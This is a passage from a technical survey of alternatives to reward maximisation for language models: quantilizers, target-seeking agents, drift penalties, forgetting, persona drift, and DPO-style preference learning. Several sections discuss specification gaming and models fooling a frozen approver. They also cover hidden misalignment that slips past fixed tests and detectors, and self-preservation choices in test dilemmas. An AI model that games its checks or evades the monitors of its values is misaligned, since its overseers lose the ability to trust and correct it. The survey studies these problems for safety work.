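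The cap also helps against the thin spikes that Cross and colleagues describe. If the base policy chooses actions in a spike 0.01% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses them at most 1% of the time.

According to *When to use quantilization*, no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilization if the hidden part of the true value can only make things worse and the base policy's average hidden loss is limited. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee disappears if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. The base policy may then look acceptable only because rare large benefits offset its harms, and the quantilizer might drop the benefits while keeping the harms. In that case, only plain imitation has a guarantee. If the possible losses are limited but the gains are not, either imitation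 or maximising has the best guarantee.

Repeated use weakens the cap, because ten decisions in a row at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it was before quantilizing. An assistant should therefore quantilize whole responses or plans, not single tokens. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to problems with many steps and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

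### Quantilizers in learned systems

A quantilizer is easy to turn into a training objective. Developers can sample responses from the reference model, keep the best-scoring fraction q for each prompt, and fine-tune on those with the usual next-token loss. If they repeat this with the new model as the base, the caps multiply, so three rounds at q = 0.1 can make a response up to a thousand times more likely. They can also skip training, draw n responses, and return a random one from the top qn. Best-of-n sampling is the extreme case, where only the top response is kept and the cap is n.

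Carey tested trained quantilizers on three games in which the proxy differed from the real aim. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the human games that scored best on the proxy. Carey compared them with agents that imitated all the human games and agents trained by reinforcement learning on the proxy.

| Game | Human games | Proxy | Reinforcement learning on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
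| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score, without a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers achieved more of the real aim than reinforcement learning in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better at Hopper, but larger values of q helped little. The quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The theoretical guarantee applied only in Video Pinball.

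Lack of data may explain part of this, since the top 1% of 380 games is only about four games. The problem would be less severe for a language model, which can generate as many samples as its developers can pay for. The experiments used small networks and five training runs per method, so they provide little evidence about how a quantilized assistant would compare with one trained on penalised reward.

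### Aiming at a target

A quantilizer still prefers higher scores. SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that do not maximise, goes further and treats the measured quantity as something of which more is not necessarily better. *Aspiration-based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* sets out the simplest version. The agent has to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target, or aspiration:

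E[ total ] = target

Buying as many apples as possible now counts as failure, unless the target happens to be the maximum.

Before acting, the agent uses a model of the world to compute the lowest and highest expected total that each action could lead to. It works backwards from the end of the task, as a maximiser would, but does so once for the maximum and once for the minimum. It then repeats these steps:

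1. For each action, take the value in the action's range that is nearest to the current target.
2. Choose one action whose value is at or below the target and one whose value is at or above it.
3. Pick between them at random, with the probabilities that make the average equal the target.
4. Act, and see what happens.
5. Set a new target at the same relative position in the new situation's range. If the old target was a quarter of the way up the action's range, the new one is a quarter of the way up what is now possible.

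Suppose a household robot can stay at home, take public transport to the market, or walk there. Walking always gets it there before closing time, but public transport does so only two times in three. At the market, the robot buys one or two packs of three apples.

| Action | Feasible range of expected apples | Value for a target of 2.5 | Value for a target of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
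| Public transport | 2 to 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 | 3.5 |

With a target of 2.5 apples, the robot might choose staying at home as the low action and walking to buy one pack of three as the high one. It then walks with probability 5/6, for an average of 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples.

The robot could instead choose public transport, which can meet the target of 2.5 exactly. This target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It averages 3.75 there by buying two packs a quarter of the time and one pack otherwise. Because it reaches the market two thirds of the time, its overall average is two thirds of 3.75, or 2.5.

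Walking and public transport can both meet a target of 3.5, so the robot may toss a coin to choose between them. If it walks, the target stays at 3.5 and it buys two packs one time in six. If it takes public transport, the target rises to 5.25 on arrival and it buys two packs three times in four.

The proof that the method works follows the same steps. Mixing two actions in the right proportions and moving the target to the same relative position both preserve the average, because both operations are linear. If the target starts within the feasible range and the world model is correct, the expected total equals the target.

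Like a cap on average harm, a target for an average cannot be written as a fixed score for each outcome. Suppose an agent can bring home 0, 3 or 6 apples, and the target is an average of 2.5. It can meet the target by mixing 0 and 3 or by mixing 0 and 6. For both mixtures to be optimal, all three outcomes would need the same score, but then every other policy would be optimal too. Rewarding closeness to the target, with −(apples − 2.5)², gives a different objective, whose optimum is to bring home three apples every time.

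### Several quantities at once

A target for apples says nothing about what the robot spends or breaks on the way. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, allow several quantities and replace the single target with a set of acceptable averages. For example, the task of buying ten oranges or apples at no more than one euro each becomes

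oranges ≥ 0, apples ≥ 0, cost ≤ oranges + apples = 10

The feasible averages now form a complicated shape. Dima and colleagues approximate it with a simpler one, whose corners are the average results of a few reference policies. Two quantities require three reference policies, whose results form a triangle, and d quantities require d + 1. At each step, the agent moves and shrinks the acceptable set to keep it inside the approximation. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions in the world model, so the method is efficient for a small model, but an assistant has far too many possible conversations to list.

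### Objections and replies

An agent can meet its target on average and still behave in extreme ways. *Aspiration-based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* gives the example of an agent whose task is to restore the pre-industrial climate, measured by global mean temperature. The agent could hit the target on average by choosing at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

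The designers reply that many policies meet the same target, so the agent can choose a moderate one. Their algorithm looks for actions whose range contains the target, as public transport does in the apple example. But if the chosen action's range doesn't contain the target, the agent behaves like a maximiser or minimiser from then on. They suggest computing the ranges from policies more moderate than the two extremes, which would make the end points less drastic.

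A general rule for moderation has been hard to find. The SatisfIA researchers considered an agent that has a week to collect fourteen apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. A rule that kept targets near the middle of their range made the agent harvest the maximum on the first two days. A rule that kept each day's change small made it do nothing for four days and harvest the maximum on the last two. The researchers attribute these results to the rules not looking ahead, and they propose more far-sighted ones. The guarantee therefore covers only hitting the target, and safety still depends on criteria that nobody has shown to be sufficient.

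The guarantee also depends on a correct world model. If the model assumes that public transport arrives two times in three, but it arrives only one time in three, a plan meant to yield 2.5 apples yields 1.25 on average. Checking the stock after each trip and adjusting the next target can correct such errors in a weekly shopping task, but not in a task that happens once and cannot be undone.

A third requirement is the most restrictive for anyone training an assistant. The SatisfIA researchers want people to write the decision rule by hand, rather than let it emerge from training, so that its properties are known in advance. A network trained to hit targets, like one trained on any other objective, might learn to pursue something else that happened to fit its training. But this requirement rules out training one network end to end, which is how developers build today's assistants. An assistant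 could still use a language model to predict the results of several plans and a fixed rule to choose among them, although the guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of those predictions.

### Training a network to hit a target

The researchers first modified existing reinforcement learning algorithms to pursue targets. They ran into problems that had more to do with the learning algorithms than with the targets, and switched to planning with a given world model. Dima and colleagues say their method would be straightforward to adapt to learning, but their paper develops only the planning version.

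The closest learned system is the decision transformer, a network that reads a desired total and predicts the next action. It is trained by ordinary prediction on records of past behaviour, each labelled with the total it achieved. The network may not achieve the requested total on average, because some of the recorded totals depended partly on luck. Suppose half the shoppers in the data walked and half took public transport. All the walkers reached the market in time and bought six apples, but a third of the riders arrived too late to buy any. Of the trips that brought home six apples, 60% were therefore on foot and 40% by public transport. A network that copies those proportions when asked for six apples gets 5.2 on average, because a third of its rides also arrive too late.

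Another option is to minimise

( E[ total ] − target )² + β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The squared-gap loss that Smith and colleagues used to balance the characters in children's stories has this form, with rates in place of totals. Its gradient pushes totals up when their average is below the target and down when it is above. The KL term determines which of the many policies that reach the target the model learns, but a policy can still reach the right average by mixing responses with very high and very low totals. Developers can detect this by plotting the distribution of totals and reading the responses at both ends.

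## Minimising drift as an aim in itself

Many of the objectives described so far penalise moving away from the reference model, but always alongside some other aim. In some other proposals, the main aim is to prevent drift, meaning change away from a starting point. These proposals differ in which starting point they use.

| What changes | Starting point | How researchers can measure the change |
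|---|---|---|
| Responses | The reference model | KL divergence between the old and new models |
| Abilities | The reference model's test scores | Fall in accuracy on tasks that the new training did not cover |
| Persona | The assistant's usual manner | Position of the model's internal activations, or a judge's rating of its replies |
| Values | What an earlier version of the model approves of | Disagreement between saved versions, or choices in test dilemmas |
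| The world | What would have happened without the assistant | Number and seriousness of the differences |

One kind of change can occur without another. A model's persona can change during a conversation while its weights stay the same, and an agent can delete someone's files even though its policy has not changed since release.

Changes in the world are especially hard to measure because the result depends on what the world is compared with. Suppose an agent has to rename one file in a shared folder, and a colleague adds three files in the meantime. Compared with the folder's original state, four things have changed, and the agent could improve its score by deleting the colleague's files. Only one thing has changed if the comparison is with how the folder would have looked without the agent. This second comparison is better, but it requires predicting events that did not happen. A plain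 count also gives renaming a file the same weight as overwriting the only copy of a thesis. Designers therefore need to weight different kinds of change differently, and learning those weights from people's judgements reintroduces a reward model.

### Why drift needs a second aim

If the only objective is to minimise KL( π ‖ π_ref ), the best policy is the unchanged model with all its faults. Leaving the model unchanged also prevents lost abilities and changed values. It does not necessarily prevent persona drift or side effects, because an unchanged model can still alter its manner or the world. However, an assistant can trivially keep its persona stable by giving the same stock reply to every message, and an agent can avoid side effects by doing nothing.

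Minimising drift becomes a usable objective once it is combined with a task to learn or a constraint to meet. The aim is then to change the model as little as possible while achieving this, which has the same optimum as maximising reward with a penalty on drift. At that optimum, the model keeps every fault of the reference model that is unrelated to the task or constraint. Suppose the reference model flatters the user in 30% of its responses, whether or not they cite a source. If it is trained to cite sources twice as often with the least possible drift, it will still flatter the user in 30% of its responses.

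In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) included a frozen model in one comparison. They joined a French-to-English model to an English-to-German one and trained the pair on French sentences with German translations. Nothing in this data required the text passed between the two models to remain good English. Both scores in the table are BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations.

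| Training of the French-to-English model | Task: French to German | Drift check: French to English |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Reinforcement learning plus the original translation training | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

The frozen model cannot drift, but it has the lowest task score in the table. Drift was also not always harmful. Under every method that trained the model, its English improved at first and only later got worse. The early improvement was probably due to the model adapting to the kind of sentence in the new data.

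Elastic Reset keeps a running average of the model's weights during reinforcement learning. At regular intervals it replaces the current weights with the average, then restarts the average from the original model. Noukhovitch and colleagues also tried it on LLaMA-7B, trained to answer technical questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty lowered the share of programming problems the model solved on its first attempt from 11.0% to 7.8%. With resets the share stayed at 11.0%, and the reward rose slightly more. These are small, old models, and the researchers chose the reset interval by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting. They also lacked an independent "gold" score of the kind Gao and colleagues used, so the higher reward may not mean better answers.

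### Does distance predict forgetting?

A developer who teaches an assistant a new skill can't retest everything it could do before, so it would help to have one number, measured on the new task alone, that predicts how much the assistant has forgotten.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose such a number. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For each task they used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, with dozens of settings. They tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. Models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off under supervised fine-tuning.

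To find out why, the researchers built a toy problem that they could train to completion hundreds of times. A small network looks at a handwritten digit and has to answer with any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network had also learned to recognise items of clothing, and its accuracy on those measured forgetting. The best predictor was

E[ KL( π_ref(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ], averaged over prompts x from the new task

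Two equally accurate models can have very different values of this quantity. Suppose that when the starting network is shown an even digit, it gives each even answer a probability of 0.18 and each odd answer a probability of 0.02. Both networks in the next table are right 99% of the time.

| After training | Each odd answer | The answer "0" | Each other even answer | KL divergence from the start |
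|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its answers | 0.002 | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.14 |
| Nearly always answers "0" | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 2.01 |

Fine-tuning on labels that map every even digit to 0 produces something like the second network. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer, so it does not push the network to stop using the other four even digits.

A curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse divergence, KL( π ‖ π_ref ), explained 93%. Measures of change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, and change in internal activations 52% to 55%. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning no longer changed only a few weights when they trained with more precise numbers, which did not round small updates away. Some earlier work had suggested that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it changes few weights.

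They also tested the explanation by changing the labels used for fine-tuning. For each image, they calculated the distribution over correct labels that required the least change from the starting network, which is the network's own probabilities for those labels, rescaled to sum to one. Fine-tuning on labels drawn from this distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. So in the toy problem, forgetting depended on the distribution the network learned, whichever algorithm taught it.

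For the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation. The researchers attributed part of the difference to noise in estimating the divergence and the accuracies. They did not repeat the least-change label experiment on a language model.

### A less regular relation in language models

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) confirms that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. In one extreme case, the larger Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on general conversation fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after supervised fine-tuning on an arithmetic game. After reinforcement learning on the same game, it was 42.0%.

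They are less convinced that KL divergence explains the contrast. For their two smallest models, they measured the same divergence as Shenfeld and colleagues, along with the average fall in accuracy on other tasks. In the table, "own answers" means fine-tuning on correct answers the model itself wrote before training, and "borrowed answers" means fine-tuning on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model.

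| Model and new task | Own answers: KL; drop | Borrowed answers: KL; drop | Reinforcement learning: KL; drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, following instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic game | 796.7; 25.3 | 1254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, following instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
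| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic game | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

In every row, reinforcement learning has both the smallest divergence and the smallest drop. But between the two kinds of fine-tuning, the one with the larger divergence had the smaller drop in four of the six rows. Divergences from different tasks are not comparable. Reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game produced a divergence of 70.6 in Llama with no drop, while fine-tuning on general knowledge produced a divergence of only 3.0 in Qwen with a drop of 14 points.

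The overall correlation was 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. This is not fully comparable with the 71%, because Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve and because the huge divergences on the arithmetic game dominate a correlation across all tasks. The reversals within single tasks are harder to explain by these differences, although each divergence was estimated from only 100 examples.

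Correct answers filtered from the starting model's output are samples from the least-change target, like the labels that did best in the toy experiment. Yet training the language models on them still caused heavy forgetting, as the column for own answers shows, most likely because the models never matched the target. Each prompt had at most five sampled answers, and a model that memorises five answers ends up far from the distribution they came from. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the models then learned the new task less well.

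On-policy training, in which a model trains on responses it has just produced, did protect old abilities. Chen and colleagues had their models write new answers at the start of each pass through the data and fine-tuned them on the correct ones. The models learned the task as well as they did with answers from other sources, with little or no forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing four training methods, two of them on-policy. Whether a method also used wrong answers made little difference.

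Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning hardly changed how much the models forgot, except when Llama was trained to follow instructions. A developer who wants to keep old abilities should therefore first make the training data on-policy, and add an explicit drift penalty only if tests show it is needed. But in a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, even reinforcement learning, which uses on-policy data, began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

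A rising divergence is a useful warning within one task and one method, but it can't replace a sample of old tests, and no single threshold will suit every task.

### Persona drift within a conversation

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measure a model's persona from its activations. They had three open models answer the same questions both normally and in the roles of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a pirate. Subtracting the average activation for the role-played answers from the average for the normal ones gives a direction v in the model's activation space. If h is the activation during a conversation, the inner product ⟨h, v⟩ measures how close the model is to its usual assistant persona.

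In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed in the assistant range while helping with code and writing. They moved away from it when users disclosed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. So the model's position depends more on the user's latest message than on gradual drift, although earlier turns influence what users write.

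Across many roles, a model's position on the axis correlated only loosely (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful replies in the next turn. A model playing a demon is about as far from the assistant as one playing an angel, but it gives more harmful replies.

To hold a model near its usual persona, Lu and colleagues propose activation capping, which changes the activation while the model writes:

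h ← h − v · min( ⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0 )

Suppose v has length 1 and the threshold τ is 5. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and raises the position to 5. If the position is 6, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. The researchers applied the rule to 8 of 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. On prompts that use a persona to elicit harmful content, the rate of harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four capability benchmarks. They chose the layers and threshold using results from these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts.

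Capping leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is not a training objective. A developer could turn it into one by adding max(0, τ − ⟨h, v⟩) to the loss, which penalises activations h whose inner product with the axis v falls below the threshold τ. The network could minimise this term trivially by adding a constant amount of v to all its activations and representing the persona along some other direction. Recomputing the axis after training would reveal this.

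A benchmark called ContextEcho measures persona from the outside, in long programming sessions. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, take a real session, copy the context at some point and ask the copy an unrelated question, so that the original session continues undisturbed. A judge rates the reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like an assistant). The control is meaningless filler text of the same length and structure:

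drift gap = average rating after filler − average rating after the real session

One question was about the model's favourite programming language. After filler, the model replied that it had no preferences and scored 3, but after the real session it chose Python and scored 0.

Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Gaps for the 22 models with full data ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. All the models read a transcript Claude had produced, so for most of them the test measures the influence of another model's style. In later tests on newer models, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 almost none.

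Ding and colleagues then measured 57 sessions and found that the gap was already there at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects produced a similar shift, so the cause is real working context in general, not the history of one session. Neither finding is what the word "drift" would suggest. Compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary, made almost no difference, with an average change of −0.03 across 169 compactions.

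The size of the effect is much less certain. Across the 57 sessions, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.165 as scored by the main judge, but five judges disagreed on whether it was positive. They agreed better on which models shifted more.

The rating scale also reflects a view of what an assistant should be like, since it counts a stated liking for Python as drift, although few users would mind it. The practical effects of a real session were mixed. Afterwards, four Anthropic models more often broke an instruction to output a single command and nothing else, and several models from other companies wrote far longer answers. But when the models continued a task with tools, the real context helped them fill in the details of tool calls correctly.

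Nearly all the models scored close to the top rating after one short exchange reminding them that they were AIs without preferences. This is weak evidence that the exchange restores a persona, because it states almost exactly what the judge rewards. An unrelated exchange with the same structure worked just as well for instructions about output format.

### Guarding values during training

A model's values are harder to test than its abilities. *Consent-Based RL*, a forum post, suggests using the model itself to test them. Developers save a copy from before reinforcement learning, and this copy has to approve each episode before the model trains on it. The copy does not change, so its standards cannot drift. Developers can also save later copies. If an early copy approves an episode and a later one rejects it, a person examines the episode and looks for what happened in training between the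 two copies.

Let a(y) be 1 if the frozen copy approves episode y and 0 otherwise. If training simply drops the rejected episodes, it raises

E[ a(y) · r(y) ]

which is a reward with a learned judge inside it. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes.

| Route | Reward for speed | Frozen copy's verdict | Contribution to the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the pavement, hitting pedestrians | 10 | Rejects | 0 |
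| Through a cardboard box with a person inside | 9 | Approves, because it recognises only a box | 9 |
| Along the road | 6 | Approves | 6 |

The best policy always drives through the box. The post raises this case, in which the trained model learns a concept that the frozen copy lacks. A later copy could object, but only if developers saved it after the model had learned about people in boxes and before training had made hitting them acceptable. The post answers that a well-meaning model would see the behaviour as a compulsion it doesn't endorse, as many smokers see smoking, and would still object when asked. It also suggests training the frozen copy to predict the environment, so that the copy learns the same concepts. The post reports no experiment on either idea.

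A commenter points out that the scheme trains the model to make its output look good to the frozen copy. The scheme is still likely to stop some bad updates, since the copy can reject an obviously harmful episode that a speed reward would reinforce. However, the copy has the same limits as the starting model. If that model rates flattery as acceptable, the copy will approve flattering episodes however common they become.

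### Selecting on a fixed measure

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) make a more general argument against fixed safeguards in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, published on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They hypothesise that an AI system with good values will generally lose them after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for good values with fixed, unreliable tests. Developers correct the bad changes that the tests detect, but the changes that the tests miss accumulate.

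Suppose 10% of the good agents in a population go bad at each step. A test catches 90% of these, and developers replace them with good ones. So 1% of the good agents go bad unnoticed at each step, which leaves 61% of the population good after 50 steps and 37% after 100. The agents that remain, good and bad, all pass the test throughout.

In a simulation of 10,000 agents, Clymer and colleagues found that the decline in the share of good agents slows down. Agents differ in how quickly they go bad, and those that go bad quickly are caught and replaced by copies of more stable ones. The share then falls only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If few agents are stable at the start, much more hidden misalignment builds up before the decline slows. In a related evolutionary model, Eicher (2026) gave each belief a test score and a true value. Even when the two had a correlation of 0.8, repeated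 testing could leave a population with deceptive beliefs.

Gradient descent adds a problem when the test relies on the model's internal states, because each update can change the test as well as the model. Clymer and colleagues illustrate this by representing a model with four numbers, including its alignment and its detector's bias. If alignment is 80% and the bias adds 10 points, the detector reads 90%. Whenever the detector registers a fault, the update improves alignment a little and also increases the bias, since either change lowers the loss. Over time the reading stays high while alignment falls. When they added a penalty for distorting the detector, alignment stopped falling before it reached zero. Such a penalty is plausible if the detector relies on representations that the model needs for other work.

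Clymer and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument. A model with hidden bad values is just as specific a configuration as a model with good ones, so random change doesn't obviously lead from good values to hidden bad ones. It would if there were far more configurations with hidden bad values, training could move between the two kinds without a rise in loss, and long training tended to end up in the more numerous kind. They know of no tests of these claims.

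Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned two models without any pressure for good values, then tested them on dilemmas between following the law and preserving themselves. Llama-70B hardly changed. GPT-4o mini's choices got worse and then improved, which the hypothesis does not predict. They think the hypothesis is probably false for current language models, and expect it to prove either wrong or harmless in the end. A reader adds that damage to fine-tuning would more likely return a model to its pretrained habits than give it coherent bad goals, and that bad behaviour learned from a task reward results from training on the wrong goal, not from drift.

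The claim that random change defeats a fixed test is speculative, but there is much better evidence that training pressure does. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall while a fixed proxy score kept rising. Of the safeguards above, consent-based training applies this kind of pressure, because it reinforces high-reward episodes that the frozen copy wrongly approves. A penalty on an internal persona direction would have the same problem. Capping that direction while the model is in use is safer in this respect, because no training step then pushes against the cap.

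Resetting a model to earlier weights undoes hidden changes as well as visible ones, because no test has to find them first. It also undoes the learning, so Elastic Reset returns the model to a running average of its weights, which keeps some of the learning and some of the drift. When training resumes, the same reward pushes the model in the same direction again. Resets can therefore limit how far unmeasured properties move between two resets, but they cannot detect whether those properties have moved.

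Developers can check for that only with a test that plays no part in training, whether in the loss, the approval of episodes or the choice between saved versions. Once they use it to choose models, they need another test. If results on the separate test get worse while the measures used for selection stay flat, the selection no longer protects what it was meant to protect.

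## Learning from preferences or automatic checks without a reward model

A penalty on drift limits how much a faulty score can affect training. Other methods train without the reward model that produces the score, using signals such as people's choices between responses or unit test results. Some change what training optimises, while others reach the same optimum more directly.

| Method | What replaces the reward model's score | What changes |
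|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of responses in which someone chose one | The procedure |
| Learning from single ratings | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each response | The procedure, and in some versions the objective |
| Nash learning | A learned model of which of two responses people prefer | The objective |
| Verifiable rewards | An automatic check | The source of the reward |
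| Internal Coherence Maximization | How well a model's own labels predict one another | The source of the labels |

### Direct preference optimisation

The best policy under penalised reward is π_ref · exp( r/β ) / Z. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

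Z is a sum over all possible responses, which is far too large to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so log Z cancels. Putting that difference into the usual reward-model loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

gap = log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) )

loss = −log σ( β · gap )

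Developers can minimise the DPO loss on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward network and without sampling new responses. The language model defines an implicit reward, β · log( π/π_ref ). Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can express every reward that the Bradley-Terry model can distinguish. With unlimited data covering every response, DPO would therefore reach the same policy as fitting a reward model and then solving the penalised problem exactly.

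With limited data, the loss may have no minimum. If people prefer one response 73% of the time, the reward difference is 1, so at β = 0.1 the gap should be 10. But most datasets contain each pair only once, with a single winner, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap grows, however close the real preference was. A variant called identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead uses the loss (β · gap − 1)², which is lowest when the gap is 1/β.

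DPO also doesn't determine what happens to responses outside the comparisons, such as a third response, C, when annotators chose A over B and nobody rated C.

| Policy | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (unrated) | Loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Keeps C as it was | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Moves towards C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

The last two policies have the same loss, although one halves the probability of the response that annotators chose. A separate reward model's score for C would also be a guess, but the policy would produce C during reinforcement learning, and someone could notice if it was bad. The model generates no responses during DPO training, so nobody sees the shift towards C until they test the model.

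### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO shows the same rise and fall in quality as reinforcement learning on a proxy reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss at seven penalty strengths. As KL divergence from the starting model grew, the models' win rate against the dataset's own summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. With weak penalties, models often peaked after training on only a quarter of the data. The decline was smaller with IPO than with the other losses, and smaller in larger models than in small ones.

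Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward tracked the win rate, so developers can't use either to decide when to stop training.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with Llama-3.2-3B. They used a "gold" reward model both to label the comparisons and to judge the results. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of its variants peaked after training on 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. The researchers attribute this to the loss approximating a KL penalty only near the reference model, which produced all the rated responses. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the penalty no longer constrains it. Sampling fresh pairs would restore the penalty, but judging them usually requires a reward model.

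Their remedy multiplies the update for each pair by

w = ( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) · ( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) )

with a cap on large values. In the three-response example, w is 0.64 for the policy that keeps C as it was and 0.06 for the one that moves towards C. Training on the pair thus nearly stops once the policy has abandoned both rated responses. At β = 0.01 the decline disappeared. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred the new method's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 74% of the time, compared with 71% for plain DPO.

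An implementation should cap w by taking the smaller of w and the limit, not the larger as in the paper's formula. It should also treat w as a constant when computing gradients, because otherwise the loss has a trivial optimum where both rated responses have a probability of zero.

### Single ratings

Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down far more readily than they compare two answers. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, describe several losses for such ratings. One of them, direct reward optimisation, comes from the same rearranged formula as DPO and minimises

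½ · ( r − V(x) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) )²

where a second network learns V(x), an estimate of β · log Z(x). Kahneman-Tversky optimisation departs further from penalised reward. It measures each response against a moving reference point and can weight bad ratings more heavily than good ones, as people tend to do with losses and gains.

Faye and colleagues propose dropping the second network and computing Z by summing π_ref · exp( r/β ) over the rated responses to each prompt. This changes the objective, because the true Z covers every possible response, and leaving out the unrated ones assigns all the probability to the rated ones. If a prompt has only one rated response, its target probability is 1 even if the rating was a thumbs-down. Averaging exp( r/β ) over samples from the reference model would avoid this. Faye and colleagues report better results than with the two older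 losses, but on small models and on data where a prompt can have several responses, which makes the flaw less visible.

### Preferences that go in a circle

All these methods assume that each response has a single score. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time, no set of scores can fit their preferences. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference requires a score difference of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A would have to score 0.41 above B, B 0.41 above C, and C 0.41 above A, so A would have to score 1.22 above itself.

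Such cycles can arise even if every annotator is consistent. If a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

When people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time, the scores that a reward model learns depend on which pairs they compared. If they compared each pair equally often, all three scores are equal, and reward training leaves the reference model unchanged. If they never compared A with C, A scores 0.81 above C, and the reward model predicts that people prefer A to C 69% of the time, although they actually prefer C 60% of the time.

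Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the score with a preference model, which reads two responses and predicts how often people would choose the first. The objective is to do as well as possible against the strongest opponent:

maximise over π:  the minimum over π′ of P( π beats π′ )

| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
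| Always A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
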